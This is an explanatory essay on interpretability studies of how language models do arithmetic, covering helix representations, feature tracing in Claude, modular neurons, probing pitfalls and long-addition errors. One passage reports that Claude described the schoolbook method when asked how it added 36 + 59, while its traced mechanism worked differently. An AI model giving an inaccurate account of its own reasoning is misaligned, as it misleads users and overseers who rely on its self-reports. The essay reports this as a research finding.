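On a circle with period T, numbers that differ by T have the same position. A number's position on the period-10 circle therefore gives its last digit, and its position on the period-2 circle shows whether it is even.

To test whether GPT-J uses this shape, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it an addition problem with the wrong first number, then replaced the model's state for that number with the helix position of the right one. At the best layer, this raised the score of the correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the model's actual state for the right number. A polynomial with as many terms raised it by only 3.09, and a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect.

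They propose that the models then add with the clock algorithm, which adds angles. For 36 + 59, the numbers lie at 216° and 324° on the period-10 circle. These angles sum to 540°, the same direction as 180°, the position of 5. On the period-100 circle, the numbers lie at 129.6° and 212.4°, which sum to 342°, the position of 95.

In GPT-J, attention heads bring the two helices to the last position, layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer. The step in the middle is missing from the evidence. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the layers use the identity

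cos(x + y) = cos x cos y - sin x sin y

but they could not isolate this calculation in the model. The pizza algorithm described earlier also ends with the correct angle, so the experiments support circular representations of the sum better than they support rotation as the way of producing them. The evidence for a helix of the sum was also weaker in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

### An estimate and a last digit

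In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku works out 36 + 59. They replaced the model's neurons with a much larger set of features that are easier to interpret, then followed how those features influenced each other and the answer. The replacement has an average error of about 22%, so they checked the main steps by intervening on the model itself.

The model adds 36 and 59 using two main paths. One works with approximate sizes, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits, and a feature for "6 plus 9" leads to one for "ends in 5". Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

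When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6 of 36, Claude answered 98, keeping the tens digit the same and changing the last digit to that of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 of 59 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but Claude answered 91.

The "6 plus 9" feature also appears in text that contains no explicit sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped Claude predict the year 1995, because the year is the volume number plus 1959. Replacing it with the feature for "9 plus 9" changed the prediction to 1998. Claude had therefore learned something more general than a list of arithmetic problems.

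When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and add the tens. This method gives the right answer, but the traced features did not work that way. Claude learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, and that training does not require its explanations to match the mechanism that produces its answers. Someone who relied on Claude's explanation would have confidently but wrongly concluded that it used the schoolbook method.

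### Whether the accounts conflict

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), a later study of Llama 3.1 8B, links the descriptions in terms of neurons and circles. When asked, for example, "What month is six months after August?", the model seems to treat August as 8, calculate 8 + 6 = 14 and convert 14 into February, rather than rotate halfway round the circle it uses to represent the months.

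The main evidence comes from swaps between tasks. Moving the relevant part of the model's state from the August question into an ordinary addition problem made the model output 14, or sometimes 114. Such swaps produced the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases and never produced a month. The circle of months appeared at the last position only in later layers, after the model had combined the two inputs.

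Feucht and colleagues traced much of the calculation to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the layer's other MLP neurons reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups that respond with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with the same period. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an account of the work by Goodfire, the company where much of it took place, describes each circle as having its own small addition problem. For 6 + 8, the module computes a remainder of 0 after division by 2, and a remainder of 4 after division by 5 and by 10.

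Those three remainders fix only the last digit, since 4, 14 and 24 share all of them. The larger circles have to supply the rest. All six periods divide 100 exactly, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. This would explain why the model sometimes answered 114. It also means the model needs other information, such as the linear part of the helix, to tell the two sums apart in ordinary addition.

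Nikankin and colleagues would classify a neuron that responds to every fifth sum as a heuristic, under the pattern "the answer leaves a certain remainder when divided by 5". Feucht and colleagues would describe the same neuron as one of several whose outputs add up to an angle. Similarly, the last-digit path in Claude corresponds to the period-10 circle, and the approximate path corresponds to the larger circles or the line. The accounts therefore largely describe similar machinery at different levels.

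Some disagreement remains because Nikankin and colleagues regard the circular features as only part of a broader mechanism. Some features in Claude support their view, such as one for sums that begin with 95, which has no simple description in terms of circles. The two accounts also make different predictions about how the neurons are organised. Each neuron should only favour the answers that fit its own pattern if the rules are independent, whereas calculating on circles also requires neurons with the same period to balance one another so that their combined output points to the right place. Feucht and colleagues show this balance for 18 + 4 on four of the circles.

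Their causal evidence for the circles has a weakness, however. To steer the model's answer by moving its state around the circles, they had to enlarge the circles to ten times a baseline derived from their natural size. Goodfire therefore calls the story "compelling, but incomplete". Such a large intervention may take the model well outside its normal states.

### Quantities that a network represents but does not send

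In these studies, the researchers looked for a description after examining the model. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, chose a task for which a formula supplies the candidate steps in advance. Given a number N, a base B and a digit position D, a network must report the digit of N at that position when N is written in base B:

digit = ⌊N/B^D⌋ mod B

The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod B" means taking the remainder after division by B. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, 255/16 = 15.94, which rounds down to 15, so the digit is 15. The formula suggests a four-step procedure: calculate the power, divide, round down and take the remainder.

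The researchers trained three ten-layer transformers on numbers below 1,000 and bases from 2 to 30. On combinations of number and base that were not in the training data, the networks gave the right answer 99.83% of the time.

Linear probes seemed to confirm the formula, but the power B^D and the quotient were also largely decodable in untrained networks, in some cases almost as well as after training. In the trained network, R², the share of variation that a probe explains, was 1.00 for the power and .96 for the quotient at the position of D, and .94 for the final digit at the answer positions. A linear formula using only N, B and D reached .50 for the quotient, so the probes were not just recovering the inputs. However, a random network also mixes its inputs in many non-linear ways, which may give a probe enough to reconstruct a quotient that the network never calculates as a step toward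 its answer.

Darade and Thorat then tested what the answer positions read from the D position. If they read the quotient, replacing what they read with the corresponding information from a problem where N is 100 should change the answer from 15 to 6, since 100/16 rounds down to 6. The replacements gave these results.

| The other problem differs in | Original answer | Other problem's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
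| N only | 100% | 0% |
| B only | 100% | 0% |
| D only | 0% | 99.84% |

The D position therefore sends the answer positions information about D, but no usable information about N or B. The quotient depends on all three, so the answer positions can't be reading it from the D position, even though a probe can recover it there almost perfectly.

The timing supports the same conclusion. Preventing the answer positions from reading the D position in layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%, but doing so only in the first three layers reduced it to 56%. The information needed for the answer therefore passes early, whereas probes found the quotient most clearly from layer 2.

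These tests rule out only one way the network could carry out the four-step procedure. A search for a smaller circuit found that information about N, B and D moves mostly separately to the answer positions and comes together there. The circuit used about 20% of the possible connections between positions across layers and was 93.4% accurate. The experiments don't explain how the network then computes the answer from the three inputs. It could still divide and take a remainder, or it could do something quite different.

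### Sums with up to 100 digits

The studies of model internals during addition all used short numbers, for which approximate and exact methods are hard to tell apart. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested larger models, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 10,000 sums, 100 for each length from 1 to 100 digits. They prompted the models to give only the answer. Newer models have since replaced these three.

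Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew longer, except for a version of Gemini that could run code. Two kinds of error accounted for 87.9% of the mistakes by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those by GPT-5 and 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The first kind of error is misalignment, in which the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted by a few places. For example, it might answer 555555 + 123456 as if the first number were 5555550. GPT-5 made mostly misalignment errors, and it was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer splits digits into groups of three, so these errors seem to depend more on how the numbers are tokenized than on how the model adds them.

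The second is getting a close carry wrong, which means carrying when a column adds up to 9 or failing to carry when it adds up to 10. Each close carry seems to go wrong independently with probability p, so the chance of getting n of them right is (1 - p)^n. In random numbers, about 19% of columns add up to 9 or 10, so a 40-digit sum has seven or eight close carries on average. With p = 5%, a model that made no other errors would get about 68% of such sums right.

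Bie and colleagues present both errors as natural failures of long addition. But the carry errors are concentrated in columns that total close to 10, which also fits an approximate method. Someone who adds columns from the right should find 4 + 6 no harder than 8 + 9, because both produce a carry. A model writes its answer from the left, so it has to know whether a carry is coming before it writes the digits on the right. If it estimates the next column's total, it will go wrong mainly when that total is close to 10.

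Models' internal states provide evidence of a similar pattern. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports that when language models add several numbers, their internal states cluster by the digit they are about to write. Within each cluster, the states are separated by the incoming carry. Errors are common when a state falls between clusters.

A transformer can also learn to compute a carry and use it. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports on a small network, trained to multiply, that represents the carry into each column as an angle on a ring. Replacing the network's states at intermediate layers confirmed that it uses this information. The network got 89% of products exactly right with spaces between the digits, but only 1% without them. Whether a model carries can therefore depend on how its input separates the digits. Nikankin and colleagues anticipated this when they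 limited their conclusions to models whose tokens combine digits.

### Deciding between heuristic and algorithm

A neuron that responds only to whether the first number is even fits the definition of a heuristic, since it uses little of the relevant information. A collection of such neurons may not fit that definition, because some neurons can respond to information that others leave out.

The two paths in Claude, one for estimating the sum and one for finding its last digit, show how partial rules could combine into an exact procedure for addition. Suppose the estimate is always within 4 of the true sum and the last digit is always right. Numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so only the true sum can have that digit and lie within 4 of the estimate. It would then be wrong to call the combined procedure a heuristic just because its parts are heuristics. But if the estimate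 becomes less accurate for larger numbers, it would also be wrong to call the procedure a general algorithm for addition.

Three criteria can help to decide: how far the mechanism generalises, what errors it makes and how briefly one can describe it.

*Range of generalisation.* A mechanism that solves every problem in some range could still be a lookup table for that range, so accuracy outside the range is better evidence. GPT-J got 80.5% of sums right with numbers up to 99 but only 23% with numbers up to 300, although the prompts also differed. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B answered all the month questions correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 36.3% of them over all sums up to 96.

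Much of the model's failure on month questions comes after the addition, although it looks like a heuristic breaking down. When Feucht and colleagues moved the model's state from month questions it had answered wrongly into ordinary addition problems, it gave the correct sum in 63% of cases. It had often worked out that October plus twenty months is 30 and then failed to convert 30 to June. Falling accuracy on long sums doesn't prove that a model is using a heuristic either, since a correct procedure with a constant risk of error at each step would also fail more often on longer problems.

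The kinds of errors a model makes can help distinguish explanations that predict the same overall accuracy. GPT-J's numerical errors were most often exactly 10 too low (45.7%) or 10 too high (27.9%). A forgotten carry would make an answer 10 too low only when the last digits add up to at least 10, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found that such sums were not significantly more common among these errors than among the others. Combining a correct last digit with an estimate that is off by more than 5 would produce errors of 10 whether or not there was a carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute the errors to the step that converts the helix into an answer, where numbers 10 apart receive similar scores. Both explanations suggest that the model isn't using the schoolbook method.

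A mechanism can fairly be called a "bag of heuristics" if its shortest accurate description is a long list of cases. A table of all sums of two numbers below 100 has 10,000 entries. The schoolbook method needs only 100 digit sums and a rule for carrying, and it works for numbers of any length. Nikankin and colleagues' description lies in between, with labels for about 3,200 neurons per operation. Describing the mechanism in terms of circles replaces many of those labels with one rule and a few periods.

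A description has to balance brevity against accuracy, as in the minimum description length approach. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons with formulas based on the helix, the neurons kept about 75% of their performance. The description has to account for the remaining performance as exceptions. The 28 neurons are a short description of one layer, but they leave the other layers as they are, so 28 can't be compared directly with the 3,200.

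Llama 3.1 8B is 98% accurate on sums of two numbers below 100, and a short description covers much of what it does. "An approximate algorithm with a limited range" seems more accurate than either of the usual labels. The models that added long numbers also fit neither label well. They roughly follow the structure of column addition, but their errors suggest that they estimate the carries.

The base-digit networks are the hardest to classify. They handle new combinations of N and B almost perfectly, which is evidence against a simple lookup table, but Darade and Thorat tested them only within the range of numbers used in training. Until someone can describe how the networks combine N, B and D at the answer positions, we have little basis for calling their procedure a heuristic or an algorithm.
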